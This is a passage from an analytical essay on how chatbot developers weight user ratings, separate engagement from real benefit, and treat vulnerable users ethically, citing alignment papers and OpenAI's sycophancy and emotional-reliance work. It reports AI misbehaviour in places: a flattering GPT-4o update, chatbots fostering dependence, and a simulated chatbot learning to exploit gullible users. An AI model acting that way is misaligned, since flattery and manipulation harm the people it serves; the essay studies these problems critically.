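All of these methods produce an average, which can leave a small group badly served even if everyone has the right weight. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove that a single reward model can't represent sufficiently diverse preferences. Their alternative sorts the feedback into groups with similar preferences, trains a reward model for each, and then looks for the chatbot that maximizes

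min(R_1, R_2, …, R_K)

where R_k is the average reward for group k. The chatbot therefore improves only when its worst-served group does. They tested the method on GPT-2 and Tulu2-7B, both small models by current standards, and found that it worked well when people's preferences differed.

The method protects each group regardless of its size. In the example, the validating reply's reward is 1.39 higher than the critical reply's for heavy users and 0.41 lower for light ones. If each group's less preferred reply scores zero, a chatbot that validates with probability p gives heavy users an average reward of 1.39p and light users 0.41(1 − p). The worse-off group does best when these are equal, at p = 23%. The answer would be the same with 500 heavy users or five, so the method removes the effect of volume but gives a tiny group as much influence as a huge one.

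It also depends on comparing heavy users' scores with light users' scores, which ratings don't support. Adding 1 to all of the heavy users' Bradley-Terry scores wouldn't change any predictions about their choices, but light users would then always appear worse off, and the chatbot would never validate anyone. To use the method, a developer has to decide what counts as serving both groups equally well. *MPO* (2025), which proposes a way to combine different preferences with less computation, also warns that this method has practical limitations.

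### Voting rules and average welfare

Researchers in social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, have asked how much average benefit users can lose when training relies on comparisons. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) assume that each user gets a benefit between 0 and 1 from each reply. They define distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average benefit to the average benefit the trained model delivers. A distortion of 2 means that, in the worst case, users get half the average benefit they could have had.

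Some loss is unavoidable because a comparison doesn't record how much someone cares. If k measures how reliably people choose the reply that benefits them more, no method that has one comparison per user can guarantee a distortion below

(k/2) × (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

when there are many possible replies. At k = 5, where someone who gets full benefit from one reply and none from the other chooses correctly 99% of the time, the limit is about 2.5. To see why, suppose that 9% of users get a benefit of 1 from one special reply and nothing from the others, while everyone else gets 0.04 from each of the others and nothing from the special one. The majority's faint preference makes their choices close to random, so the special reply wins about half of its comparisons. It looks no better than the rest, although its average benefit is about 2.5 times as high.

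Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning from human feedback reaches this limit. This method skips the reward model and looks for a mix of replies that no other mix would beat in more than half of comparisons. They also show that standard training can do exponentially worse as k rises when a penalty keeps the chatbot close to its starting point.

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) traces that exponential loss to a mismatch between the replies people compared and the replies the starting model tends to write. If the two match, standard training (with limits on extreme rewards) comes within a constant factor of the best possible result. If they don't, the loss grows with the mismatch but stays moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. Both papers can be right, because Gölz and colleagues' worst case relies on comparisons dominated by a reply the starting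 model almost never gives.

For user feedback, the newer result is fairly reassuring, since people mostly rate replies that a recent version of the chatbot wrote. Old logs and comparisons between two different models, such as those Cai and Li's reliability method needs, would increase the mismatch. But the results take the balance of voters as given, and Gölz and colleagues assume that each user gives the same number of comparisons. If some users give more than others, even the best method would optimize for an average over ratings instead of people.

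Changing the voting rule without reweighting the data can make things worse for light users. In the earlier three-way contest, when heavy users supplied 65% of the ratings, standard training still chose the balanced reply, which light users liked best, but Nash learning would always pick the validating reply, because it beats each alternative with 65% of the vote. When each user has equal weight, heavy users hold only 5% of the vote and both methods choose the balanced reply.

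In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) extend Nash learning so that its guarantee holds for every group on a list at once, even if the groups overlap. The chatbot can then answer members of different groups differently. They tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training and the remaining ratings to measure satisfaction. Distortion in the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning.

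A company could put heavy and light users on such a list, since it knows how active its customers are. But it would have to choose the groups in advance and know which ones a user belongs to whenever the chatbot answers. For the same accuracy, a group a hundredth the size of another also requires a whole sample a hundred times as large. And the theory requires one comparison from each independently sampled user, which in the example means discarding 5,900 of the 6,900 ratings. Because this caps each user at one comparison, the guarantee already assumes that users are weighted equally.

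### Duplicate accounts and anonymous users

Nearly all of these methods require the developer to know which ratings came from the same person. Anthropic's practice of separating feedback from user IDs may therefore rule out caps and per-user weights. Even when ratings are linked to accounts, one person may have several accounts and a family may share one.

Equal weighting also gives people a reason to open more accounts. If someone divides n ratings evenly among m accounts, their total weight becomes

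m × (n/m)^α = m^(1 − α) × n^α

Under per-message weighting, a person gains no influence by splitting their ratings across several accounts. Using 50 accounts multiplies their influence by about seven with α = 0.5, and by 50 with equal weights. A person can also get around a cap of 10 ratings per user by spreading 100 ratings over 10 accounts. Most users have no motive to do this, but a political campaign or a company promoting a product might. Per-message weighting can be manipulated too, since anyone can gain influence by submitting more ratings. Developers can make duplicate accounts harder to create by asking for a phone number or identity document, but this requires collecting more personal data.

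Some services have no accounts. The French government runs compar:IA, a public website where people compare replies from two unnamed models. It had received over 250,000 votes and 300,000 visitors by February 2026 (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, *compar:IA*, 2026). Visitors don't register, and the site stores only short-term session IDs, so that anyone can take part easily and with little risk to their privacy. The site is popular in schools, but a class of 30 students who each visit once looks the same in its data as one person who returns on 30 days.

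The site also records nothing about visitors' age, occupation or education. Termignon and colleagues believe their voters are more interested in AI than the general public, but acknowledge that without this information they cannot use weights to correct imbalances in who takes part. They are considering optional accounts and voluntary questions about users' backgrounds. These would allow some weighting, but only for people willing to identify themselves, who may differ from those who aren't.

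## Replacing approval with better measures of benefit

Reweighting changes whose approval counts, but people can approve of something, or keep coming back to it, even when it does them no good. Even a perfect per-user average wouldn't correct for this, so some researchers and companies have looked for measures that come closer to benefit.

### Two selves, one usage log

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a person browsing an online feed as two selves. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the person continues to the next one without thinking. If it doesn't, the reflective self decides whether to stay. The model treats the reflective self's preferences as the person's real ones. The reflective self knows its own weakness, so before opening the app it weighs what it expects to gain against the time it expects to waste.

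At the start of a visit, each item is worth v to the reflective self and costs one unit, the value of whatever else the person could be doing. After each item, the reflective self still wants more with probability q, so its interest lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average. Once it has had enough, the impulsive self keeps the visit going with probability p at each step. That adds p/(1 − p) items, which cost one unit each and give nothing back. So

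length of visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − 1)/(1 − q) − p/(1 − p)

The impulsive items make the visit longer and the benefit smaller. Suppose that the items are a chatbot's replies, that v is 1.5, and that q starts at 0.9:

| Version of the chatbot | Replies per visit | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Original (p = 0) | 10 | 5 |
| Holds the reflective self's interest for longer (q = 0.93) | 14 | 7 |
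| Harder to put down (p = 0.8) | 14 | 1 |
| Harder still (p = 0.83) | 15 | 0 |

A company that sees only the length of visits can't tell the two middle rows apart, although one version is seven times as beneficial as the other. Kleinberg and colleagues call the pull of "one more item" moreishness. They prove that if a company can change only moreishness, the version with the longest visits gives users no net benefit. Use climbs steadily as moreishness increases to that point, then drops to zero because the reflective self stays away. The model already assumes that the company wants only to make its users happy, so better motives wouldn't solve the problem.

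More use can sometimes mean more benefit. Suppose replies also become more valuable as they become more moreish, with v rising from 1.5 towards 2.5 as p rises from 0 towards 1. Net benefit then rises from 5 to 9.7 as visits lengthen from 10 replies to about 12, but falls to zero by 24 replies.

The model fits a chatbot less well than a feed, because writing a message takes more effort than scrolling. It also leaves out how past use changes what an addicted person wants later. In the model, the reflective self can always stay away, so nobody opens the app expecting to end up worse off, but a dependent user may be unable to stay away. The reflective self may also sometimes want to be led. *Who's in Charge?*, the study of Claude conversations, suggests "a robust human desire to defer" as one possible reason users rated risky conversations highly.

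### Inferring benefit from when people return

Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, look for the reflective self in the timing of people's visits. They assume that both impulse and benefit bring people back, but that the effect of impulse fades sooner. In their model, the rate at which someone visits is

μ + Σ (a × β₁e^(−β₁s) + b × β₂e^(−β₂s))

where μ is a base rate, the sum runs over past visits, and s is the time since each one. Each past visit triggers an average of a further visits through impulse and b through benefit. The decay rates β₁ and β₂ set how fast the two effects fade, with β₁ the larger.

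Their simulations mostly used decay rates of 4 for impulse and 1 for benefit. If the unit of time is a day, only 2% of the impulsive pull remains after one day, compared with 37% of the pull from benefit. Suppose two kinds of conversation each trigger half a return visit on average. In a gripping one, impulse accounts for 0.4 of a visit and benefit for 0.1, and in a useful one the figures are reversed. Only 9% of the return visits triggered by the gripping conversation come after the first day, compared with 30% for the useful one. Looking at when people return is more subtle than rewarding retention. Agarwal and colleagues warn that a company could raise its number of daily active users by making each session so gripping that impulse alone brings people back.

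They proved that the two effects can be separated under certain conditions, and tested the method on simulated users. Recommendations based on estimated benefit achieved the highest benefit possible in the simulation. Recommendations based on engagement achieved roughly half that once the users' impulsive and reflective tastes conflicted even slightly.

Using the method on a chatbot would be much harder. One experiment used about a million visits by a single simulated user, and a person who opened a chatbot ten times a day would need 280 years to reach that number. A company could pool data from people who behave alike, as Agarwal and colleagues suggest, but heavy users would then supply most of the visits in each pool. The proof also assumes that what people see doesn't depend on when they visited before, which isn't true of a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations.

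Dependence is a more basic problem, because the method identifies benefit as whichever effect fades more slowly. When the two effects faded equally fast in the simulation, the method made large errors in estimating what the user found beneficial and what was merely gripping. Agarwal and colleagues say that they don't model long-term addiction. If someone's attachment to a chatbot lasts for months while the usefulness of any one answer fades in a week, the method would mistake each for the other and recommend more of what keeps the person attached. It would also undervalue a conversation that solved a problem for good and gave the user no reason to return.

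Agarwal and colleagues cite evidence that benefit and long-term retention go together on average, and they expect their method to indicate benefit correctly more often than engagement does. That is plausible for most people and most uses. But long-term retention can't test for dependence, because dependent users also keep coming back.

### What OpenAI says and what it tracks

OpenAI uses a simpler version of this idea. After withdrawing the flattering update of April 2025, it promised in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* to change its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". That August, it wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people had done what they came to do. It also began suggesting breaks during long sessions. But it said it also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which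 it takes as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. It said it was working on better measures of long-term usefulness but didn't describe them.

Two months later, Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told employees that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. One goal was to increase daily active users by 5% by the end of the year, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, which quotes the *New York Times* investigation. According to a news report that Low (2025) reproduced on a blog in December, Sam Altman, the chief executive, thought OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of relying on user feedback and could now enjoy the upside, a large rise in daily active users.

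In March 2026, an interviewer on BG2Pod's *ChatGPT* (2026) asked Turley to divide 100 points among the company's metrics, and he put them all on long-term retention. He argued that if enough people come back after three months, ChatGPT must be solving their problems. He also said that no single metric was enough and that the true measure was whether people achieved their goals.

OpenAI may well have stopped treating time spent as a goal, but it still treats getting users to return as one. Checking whether users return after three months is better than checking after a day, since a passing impulse will have faded by then, but a dependent user will also be back after three months. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* discusses plans for advertising alongside record numbers of daily and weekly users, and those plans would give the company another reason to want frequent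 visits. This evidence concerns the company's goals and dashboards, and doesn't show that OpenAI puts retention directly into the training reward.

### Asking people later

A company could instead use delayed surveys, which ask users days or weeks after a conversation whether it helped, or whether they regret what they did because of it. YouTube and Facebook have both asked users whether what they saw was worth their time. Since few users would answer, a chatbot developer would probably train a model to predict the answers from the conversation, then use those predictions as a reward, much as developers already do with thumbs-up ratings.

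Waiting to survey chatbot users would probably change their answers. In the British experiment on personal advice, most people took the chatbot's advice but were no better off than the control group weeks later. Some Claude users regretted sending messages that Claude wrote for them. A later survey could record such regret even if it came after the conversation ended.

A developer could use the survey to interpret other signals without making it a reward. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that even a small amount of extra data could help a platform learn which of its content is moreish. For instance, if people regretted long role-play sessions but not long coding sessions, a developer could stop treating length as a good sign in role-play.

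Delayed surveys also have response bias, which can again favor heavy users. Suppose a company sends a survey inside its app to 1,000 randomly chosen people, of whom 200 are heavy users. If 40% of the heavy users answer and 5% of the others do, heavy users supply 80 of the 120 answers. If 70% of heavy users and 40% of the others would say the chatbot helped, the survey result will be 60%, while the figure for all 1,000 people is 46%.

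Weighting can correct for that, as it can for ratings, but not for people who stayed silent because of what happened to them. Someone who quit in disgust may never see the question, someone in a crisis may not feel like answering, and an angry user may be especially keen to answer. Email would reach some people who left, but not all of them would reply.

Even if everyone responded, a delayed survey would miss harm that people don't recognize. The Claude users who approved of conversations that had misled them might still approve a month later. A chatbot trained to earn good survey answers could also learn to persuade people that it had helped them. The delay makes this harder than earning a thumbs-up, but a chatbot that talks to someone every day has many chances to influence their answer.

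### Standards written by clinicians

Clinicians can judge a reply without asking whether the user liked it. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) describes work with more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors, who wrote ideal replies, rated the models' replies and advised the company. OpenAI used this work and its own policies to write detailed guides to good and bad behavior, then trained its model to follow them. One guide covers emotional reliance, in which someone becomes attached to the chatbot at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. If a user says they prefer talking to AI, for example, the model should respond warmly but encourage contact with other people.

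OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment. It had over 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% is more than 1.2 million people. The two rates don't show whether these people were heavy users. If they sent an average number of messages, about one in five of their messages showed such signs, and if they sent five times the average, about one in 25 did. OpenAI warns that its detection system produces false positives and that the estimates could change substantially.

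The company reported these improvements in how its model handled emotional reliance:

| Measure | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Replies in live traffic that fell short of the guide | GPT-5 in August 2025 | About 80% fewer |
| Undesired replies to hard cases, as judged by clinicians | GPT-4o | 42% fewer |
| Compliance on an automated test of hard cases | GPT-5 in August 2025 | 97%, up from 50% |

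The automated test gives the most impressive result but is probably the least informative. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company built the test around cases its existing models handled badly. The old model was therefore bound to score poorly, and some of the gain would have appeared even if the new model were no better overall. The clinicians' judgments are better evidence because they don't rely on an AI grader, although the clinicians agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time.

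OpenAI now tests its models in long conversations with simulated users who try to provoke bad replies. *GPT-5.6* (OpenAI, August 2026) reports that 3.9% of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies in the emotional-reliance test violated policy, compared with 1.1% for the previous default model. OpenAI did not find this difference statistically significant, and saw no increase in bad replies in live experiments. But if violations were independent, a conversation with 20 replies would have a 55% chance of containing at least one, compared with 20% for the previous model. The true figures are probably lower, since violations tend to cluster and ordinary users aren't trying to provoke them.

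All of these tests grade the reply, not what happens to the person. In *GPT 5.5*, a review of an earlier OpenAI model, Zvi objects that the company's mental-health tests check only whether the model broke a policy. A model could pass with replies that are safe but useless. A grader who sees one conversation also can't tell whether it is the user's first that week or their fiftieth. OpenAI has since added "safety summaries" to help ChatGPT detect risks that become clear only over time, but these cover self-harm and harm to others, not emotional reliance, which almost by definition develops over time.

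### Where to allow user feedback

None of these measures can fully replace users' ratings, so developers still have to decide how to use the ratings. The most cautious way to use them in every domain is to treat them as fault reports. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, as OpenAI noted after the sycophancy episode, and an engineer can investigate it. OpenAI already does this for factual errors. It built a test from conversations that users had flagged as wrong, and a grading model with web access checks the new model's answers. GPT-5.6 Sol made about 60% fewer factual errors on that test than its predecessor.

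Under this design, a user who sends a hundred reports helps find more faults but doesn't get a hundred votes on how the chatbot should behave. Heavy users are good at finding faults because they try more things, and they would still influence which problems the company noticed first. The main drawback is that the company would lose what it could learn from praise, such as which of two correct explanations people find clearer. Users also wouldn't report harmful behavior that they enjoy.

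A developer who wants to keep that information can train on approval under fixed behavioral rules. The rules must act as limits rather than as another score in a weighted sum, because enough approval can outweigh any score. Suppose users give a flattering reply 9 points, a mildly flattering one 8 and a candid one 6, and the rules forbid only the first. Training then favors the mildly flattering reply. The rules remove the worst behavior, but approval still pushes the chatbot toward the edge of what they allow, as it did when Williams and colleagues screened their training data.

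The rules also need to be right. OpenAI's clinicians disagreed about roughly a quarter of replies, so a developer who writes a rule on emotional reliance has to decide questions that experts still dispute. A few hundred experts are also a much smaller group than the heavy users whose influence they would limit. The experts are trained and don't crave the next reply, which is a good reason to trust their judgment on delusions or suicide, but a weaker reason to trust it on how much comfort a lonely person should accept from a machine. The developer needs some way to find out if users keep objecting to a rule.

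The strictest design leaves feedback on personal and emotional conversations out of training. Approval seems least reliable there, and users usually can't check an answer the way a programmer can by running code. But without this feedback, the developer learns less about what helps people in distress. A bad rating is useful if the user gave it because the reply was cold, or because it recited a hotline number when they wanted to talk about their day. Clinicians and paid raters, who aren't part of the conversation, could replace only some of this information.

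A filter that excludes personal conversations would also miss some. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 rated conversations are personal, and that a classifier catches 90 of them but wrongly removes 45 of the others. Personal conversations would fall from 10% of the data to about 1%. Even that share could still matter. In Williams and colleagues' simulation, 2% of users were enough to cause harm, although the chatbot had a clear label to identify them. Habits also spread between topics in that simulation, so a chatbot that learned to flatter programmers might also flatter the bereaved.

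For personal conversations, the best choice at present is probably to use ratings only as fault reports, train on clinicians' standards, and use delayed surveys to check whether those standards help. Developers could then still act on the complaint about the hotline number without rewarding the chatbot for being liked. For coding and similar work, where people can check the results, training on approval under firm rules loses less and carries less risk.

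Either policy would need to cover release decisions as well as training. Otherwise, people whose emotional conversations the company had excluded from training would still influence which version wins an A/B test by coming back the next day. OpenAI has committed to blocking a launch over bad behavior even when the A/B test looks good. That commitment is hardest to keep when fewer people return to the safer version. Turley described roughly this situation to employees in October 2025.

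## The ethics of learning from vulnerable users

A vulnerable user is someone whose condition or circumstances make them easier to harm or manipulate, whether or not they use a chatbot heavily. A developer who trains a model on their ratings, conversations and return visits may be exploiting them. But excluding this data may leave them with a worse chatbot, and may treat an adult's choices as symptoms.

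### Profiting from a condition the product may worsen

Suppose a man can't sleep after his divorce and talks to a chatbot until three every morning. He has begun to feel anxious on nights when he can't talk to it. The company records long conversations, high ratings and daily visits, and trains its model on them. It gets a more engaging product from behavior caused by his distress, and the new version may make it harder for him to stop. Other people, who had no say in this, get a chatbot whose manner comes partly from his conversations.

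The company may be exploiting the man even if he enjoys the conversations and is glad that the app exists. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer argued that a deal can leave both sides better off and still be exploitative, as when a tow-truck driver charges a stranded motorist ten times the usual price. Robert Goodin, another philosopher, argued that the wrong lies in taking advantage of a weakness that ought to have prompted protection. By Goodin's standard, the company exploits the man if it can see that he is struggling to stop and still counts his visits as a success.

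Learning from people in a bad state isn't wrong in itself, however. Hospitals learn from the records of patients who are there only because they are ill, and few people object, because the purpose is to treat such patients better. A developer can likewise use the man's complaints to find out where the chatbot fails lonely people. But a developer who rewards the chatbot for whatever keeps him up at night is using similar data for the opposite purpose, like a casino that studies problem gamblers to find out which machines they can't leave.

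The company might also answer, correctly, that one man's ratings barely change a model, but small gains from each of a million people add up to a large one. Ignorance is a better defense, because the evidence that chatbots cause dependence is weak and a company can't knowingly take advantage of a condition it hasn't noticed. This defense gets weaker as companies measure more. OpenAI has estimated how many of its users show heightened emotional attachment each week, so it knows the group exists, even if it doesn't know whether ChatGPT caused the attachment.

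Paying people for their data would be a poor remedy. Those who had the most trouble stopping would earn the most by continuing, and the payments would not help the other people who use the resulting chatbot.

### The cost of leaving people out

US drug regulators have already tried to protect people by leaving them out of the data. From 1977 to 1993, the Food and Drug Administration advised drug companies to exclude women who could become pregnant from early trials. Doctors still prescribed the drugs to women, with less evidence about how women responded to them. In 2013, two decades after approving the sleeping pill zolpidem, the agency halved the recommended dose for women because their bodies clear the drug more slowly.

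A developer who discards feedback from people in crisis could make a similar mistake. People in crisis would still turn to the chatbot late at night, when they may have nobody else to ask, but it would have learned how to answer them from raters who were not in distress. Someone who has lived through psychosis may notice problems with a reply that a clinician would miss.

This is a strong argument for keeping the data, but it gives little reason to reward models for users' approval. An opioid trial has to include patients in pain, but researchers measure pain, side effects and addiction rather than how much those patients want another dose. Similarly, a developer can learn from distressed users' complaints and from later surveys, and can pay people who have experienced depression or psychosis to help clinicians write the standards. But people who have recovered can take part more easily than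 people who are currently ill, so a panel would only partly represent those in crisis.

### Heavy use for good reasons

Someone with a speech impairment may use a chatbot to prepare for most of their conversations. An autistic person may rehearse a phone call ten times before making it, and a carer who can't leave the house may have nobody else to talk to at night. In the usage logs, all three could look much like the divorced man. A developer that discounted their choices because they use the product heavily would be treating a sensible response to their circumstances as an illness.

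The philosopher Miranda Fricker calls it testimonial injustice when people give someone's word less credit because of a prejudice about their group. A developer who assumed that heavy users don't know what is good for them would be doing this on a very large scale. The assumption would also usually be wrong, since on the rough estimate given earlier, about 70% of the heaviest tenth of users are not among the most dependent tenth.

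But a developer can limit heavy users' influence without judging why they rate so often, by giving every user's ratings the same total weight. This need not insult heavy users, just as limiting each voter to one vote doesn't insult voters. The charge of disrespect applies to schemes that give some users less than an equal share, for example by discarding the ratings of anyone a classifier marks as dependent.

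Excluding someone's conversations from training is also different from interfering with their life. A company can let the carer talk all night without using those conversations to train the chatbot for everyone else. But leaving them out can still affect the carer, who also uses the retrained chatbot and may find it colder than before.

### When to discount a preference

Philosophers call a preference adaptive if someone formed it by adjusting to limited options. Jon Elster took the idea from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox never chose to stop wanting them, so his new opinion is weak evidence of whether the grapes would do him good. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum applied similar reasoning to poverty and the position of women. People who have never had much may report that they are satisfied, so a survey of satisfaction can hide severe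 deprivation.

A person who prefers a chatbot's company after years without friends may do so because friendship has seemed out of reach. If one good friendship would change their mind, their enthusiasm is weak evidence that a chatbot's company is what they need. Their ratings can still be good evidence of which replies are better, because a rating usually compares one reply with another, not a chatbot with a friend. A lonely person may be an excellent judge of which reply is kinder or more useful.

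Dependence raises a further problem because the product may have created the preference it satisfies. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued in 1958 that if producers create wants, satisfying those wants is a poor justification for production. He called this creation of wants the dependence effect. Friedrich Hayek replied in 1961 that people acquire nearly all their wants beyond the most basic from the world around them, such as a taste for literature, and that this doesn't make the wants unimportant. Hayek's reply also applies to chatbots. In the experiments described earlier, five minutes of emotional support from an AI made people more willing to choose it again, but this doesn't by itself make the preference unimportant, since people also come to like opera by hearing it.

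It is better to ask whether a person would stand by a preference after learning how it arose than to ask where it came from. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described an unwilling addict, who wants the drug but wishes he didn't. *Who's in Charge?*, the study of Claude conversations, uses a related standard. It defines values as deeper principles that guide someone across many situations, rather than passing preferences, and it counts people as disempowered when their judgments or actions depart from those values. Relying on a tool or choosing to defer to others doesn't meet that definition by itself. For example, someone who has GPS is no worse off by this standard for having forgotten how to navigate by the stars.

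The researchers also warn that an AI which substitutes its own value judgments for the user's may disempower that person, however good its intentions. A developer who discounts people's preferences on their behalf runs the same risk. Elizabeth Barnes identified a related problem in debates about disability. When disabled people say they are content, critics sometimes dismiss this as an adaptive preference, but those critics are assuming that disability is bad for them, which is the point in dispute. Similarly, a developer who considers a preference for talking to a chatbot unhealthy needs evidence other than the preference itself.

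The evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as regret, failed attempts to cut down, or damage to things the person says they care about. Serene Khader, who writes about adaptive preferences in development work, argues that outsiders who suspect such a preference should deliberate with the people concerned and not simply override them. On this approach, a developer would have grounds to discount the high ratings of someone who has tried three times to stop using the chatbot at night, but not in the carer's case.

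### Equal votes or votes by stake

Counting each person once keeps people from gaining influence by having more free time, and the developer doesn't have to judge whose life the chatbot affects most. But Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey argued in 2010 that power over a decision should be proportional to people's stakes in it, meaning how much it affects their interests, so equal votes are right only when the stakes are equal.

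The earlier example of a college-admissions chatbot shows the appeal of weighting votes in proportion to stakes. Suppose that 20 of its 100 customers come from low-income families and would each lose 10 units of benefit if it stopped mentioning grants, while the other 80 would each gain one unit. Customers would vote 80 to 20 to stop the chatbot from mentioning grants if their votes counted equally, but 200 to 80 to keep the information if their votes were weighted by stakes. Each side's total weight equals the benefit it has at stake, so the weighted vote always picks the option with the greater total benefit, provided that people vote for what benefits them.

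For a trait that affects every conversation, such as tone, this principle would give heavy users more say because they experience it more. But how much someone uses a chatbot is a poor measure of what they have at stake. One conversation about leaving a violent partner may matter more than a year of questions about spreadsheets, and someone with no access to a therapist may have more at stake than someone who sees one every week. People who never use the chatbot can also have a stake, such as a husband it has called a narcissist. Weighting votes by stake rather than by message would therefore give some light users more influence.

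Dependence can raise a person's stake and make their choices less informative at the same time. Suppose that a choice between two replies makes a difference of s to a user, and that the user picks the better reply for themselves with probability q. If either reply was equally likely to be the better one beforehand, the expected benefit of following the user's choice is

qs − (1 − q)s = s(2q − 1)

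A developer who wants the greatest total benefit should weight each choice by this amount. With invented numbers, the weights might be:

| User | Stake (s) | Chance of picking the better reply (q) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light user | 1 | 90% | 0.8 |
| Heavy user who isn't dependent | 5 | 90% | 4 |
| Dependent user | 5 | 60% | 1 |
| Dependent user who does no better than chance | 5 | 50% | 0 |

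The dependent user has five times as much at stake as the light user but gets only slightly more weight. If q fell below 50%, the formula would give a negative weight, so the developer would do the opposite of what the person asked for. It is hard to imagine evidence good enough to justify that.

Dependent users' mistakes may also lean in one direction. Suppose that a validating reply is better for half of them, and that 95% of that half choose it. Of the other half, who would benefit more from criticism, 60% choose validation anyway. A choice of validation is then right 61% of the time, and a choice of criticism 89% of the time, so the formula gives the critical choice more than three times the weight. This discounts a kind of choice instead of a kind of person, which seems more respectful. But it also means that developers listen to people mainly when they confirm the developers' suspicions,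 and nobody has published the figures needed to set the weights fairly.

Giving users influence in proportion to their stake has another drawback when a company can affect the stakes. People who can't easily leave a product have more at stake in how it behaves, so a company that made its users dependent would also increase their influence over the product that keeps them dependent. Giving every user equal weight avoids this and is probably the better default. Democracies mostly protect minorities who have a lot at stake by giving them rights rather than extra votes. A developer could similarly set fixed rules, such as requiring the admissions chatbot to mention grants whatever its customers prefer.

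### Consent to training

Phang and colleagues, the OpenAI and MIT researchers, believe platforms should tell users about any experiment on their emotional well-being and let them opt in, particularly if the researchers are looking for harm. They followed this rule in their trial, which an ethics board approved. Participants gave explicit, informed consent to the analysis of their individual data. In the study of live ChatGPT use, they protected privacy by keeping only the classifiers' labels, linked to internal user IDs.

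Companies usually train on users' conversations without asking first, as OpenAI does with individual users unless they opt out. Yet training a chatbot to be warmer, or testing a warmer version on a million people, may affect well-being more than the month-long trial did. If researchers should ask for consent before measuring such effects, companies have at least as much reason to ask before causing them, especially when they don't measure them.

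Companies can reply that they change their products all the time and can't ask permission for each change. The bioethicist Michelle Meyer points out that people often object to an experiment comparing two policies even when they would accept either policy without a test, which she calls the A/B illusion. If a company is allowed to release either version of a chatbot, comparing them first seems better than guessing. But this defense works only if both versions are acceptable. In 2012, Facebook changed the mix of emotional posts in nearly 700,000 users' news feeds to see whether moods spread, and treated the users' acceptance of its terms as consent. The journal that published the results later added a statement of concern. The need for consent should probably depend on how much a change could harm people, whether or not the company randomizes it.

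At OpenAI, a single rating can override a user's opt-out from training for the whole conversation. A person in crisis who clicks thumbs-down on a cold answer probably means to complain and is unlikely to be thinking about the terms for data use. The company could solve this by accepting the complaint immediately and asking a few days later whether it may also train on the conversation.

However, asking people to opt in would make the data less representative. Suppose 10% of users are in crisis, and 10% of them agree to share their conversations, compared with 30% of everyone else. People in crisis would then supply under 4% of the shared data. The opt-in rule would protect each of them but leave the model with less evidence about people in crisis, so the developer would need to recruit and pay some of them to make up for it.

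People also need to decide whether their data can be used before training starts. After that, according to ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI*, the right to object becomes largely theoretical because there is no obvious way to remove one person's contribution from a trained model. A dependent user's consent also means more if they can refuse without losing anything. Someone who feels unable to give up a chatbot can't freely refuse its terms if refusing would cut off their access.

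### Finding vulnerable users

A developer who wants to protect vulnerable users, or treat their ratings differently, first has to identify them. The inference is sensitive, and it will often be wrong. Suppose that 0.15% of users are emotionally dependent, in line with OpenAI's estimate of heightened attachment. Among a million users, even a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else would flag 1,350 people correctly and 9,985 incorrectly, so 88% of the people flagged wouldn't be emotionally dependent.

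The harm from these errors depends on what the company does with the list. A wrongly flagged person would lose little if the chatbot suggested taking a break. If the company discarded flagged users' ratings without telling them, almost 10,000 people would mistakenly lose their influence on what the chatbot learns. An advertiser could use the same list to target people who are lonely and find it hard to stop talking, and so could the chatbot if it had access. In the simulation described earlier, a short note that a user was gullible was enough for the chatbot to learn whom to exploit.

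Classifiers that detect emotional engagement are already easy to obtain. Phang and colleagues published the prompts for theirs, which lets outside researchers check and reuse their methods but also lets anyone with chat logs run the same classifiers for other purposes.

Some protections don't require developers to search for vulnerable users. To weight users equally, a developer only has to know which ratings came from the same account. Filtering out sensitive conversations one at a time requires inferences about their content, but no lasting record about a person. Such filtering works less well for dependence, which may show only across many conversations. A company could calculate a dependence score inside the training system, use it to weight the user's ratings and then delete it, without sharing it with the chatbot or the advertising department. Outsiders would have to trust that the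 company had done this, unless an auditor could check.

### European law

The laws described here cover what a finished chatbot may do to people and which data require consent. None of them limits how much one user, or one kind of user, may influence a reward model.

The EU's AI Act includes two relevant bans, reproduced in full on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Article 5(1)(b) covers AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Article 5(1)(a) covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, whoever the target is. Both apply only if the system is meant to materially distort someone's behavior, or does so, and this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A system must meet every condition to be illegal, according to *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.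 The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the goal as preserving people's ability to make autonomous decisions.

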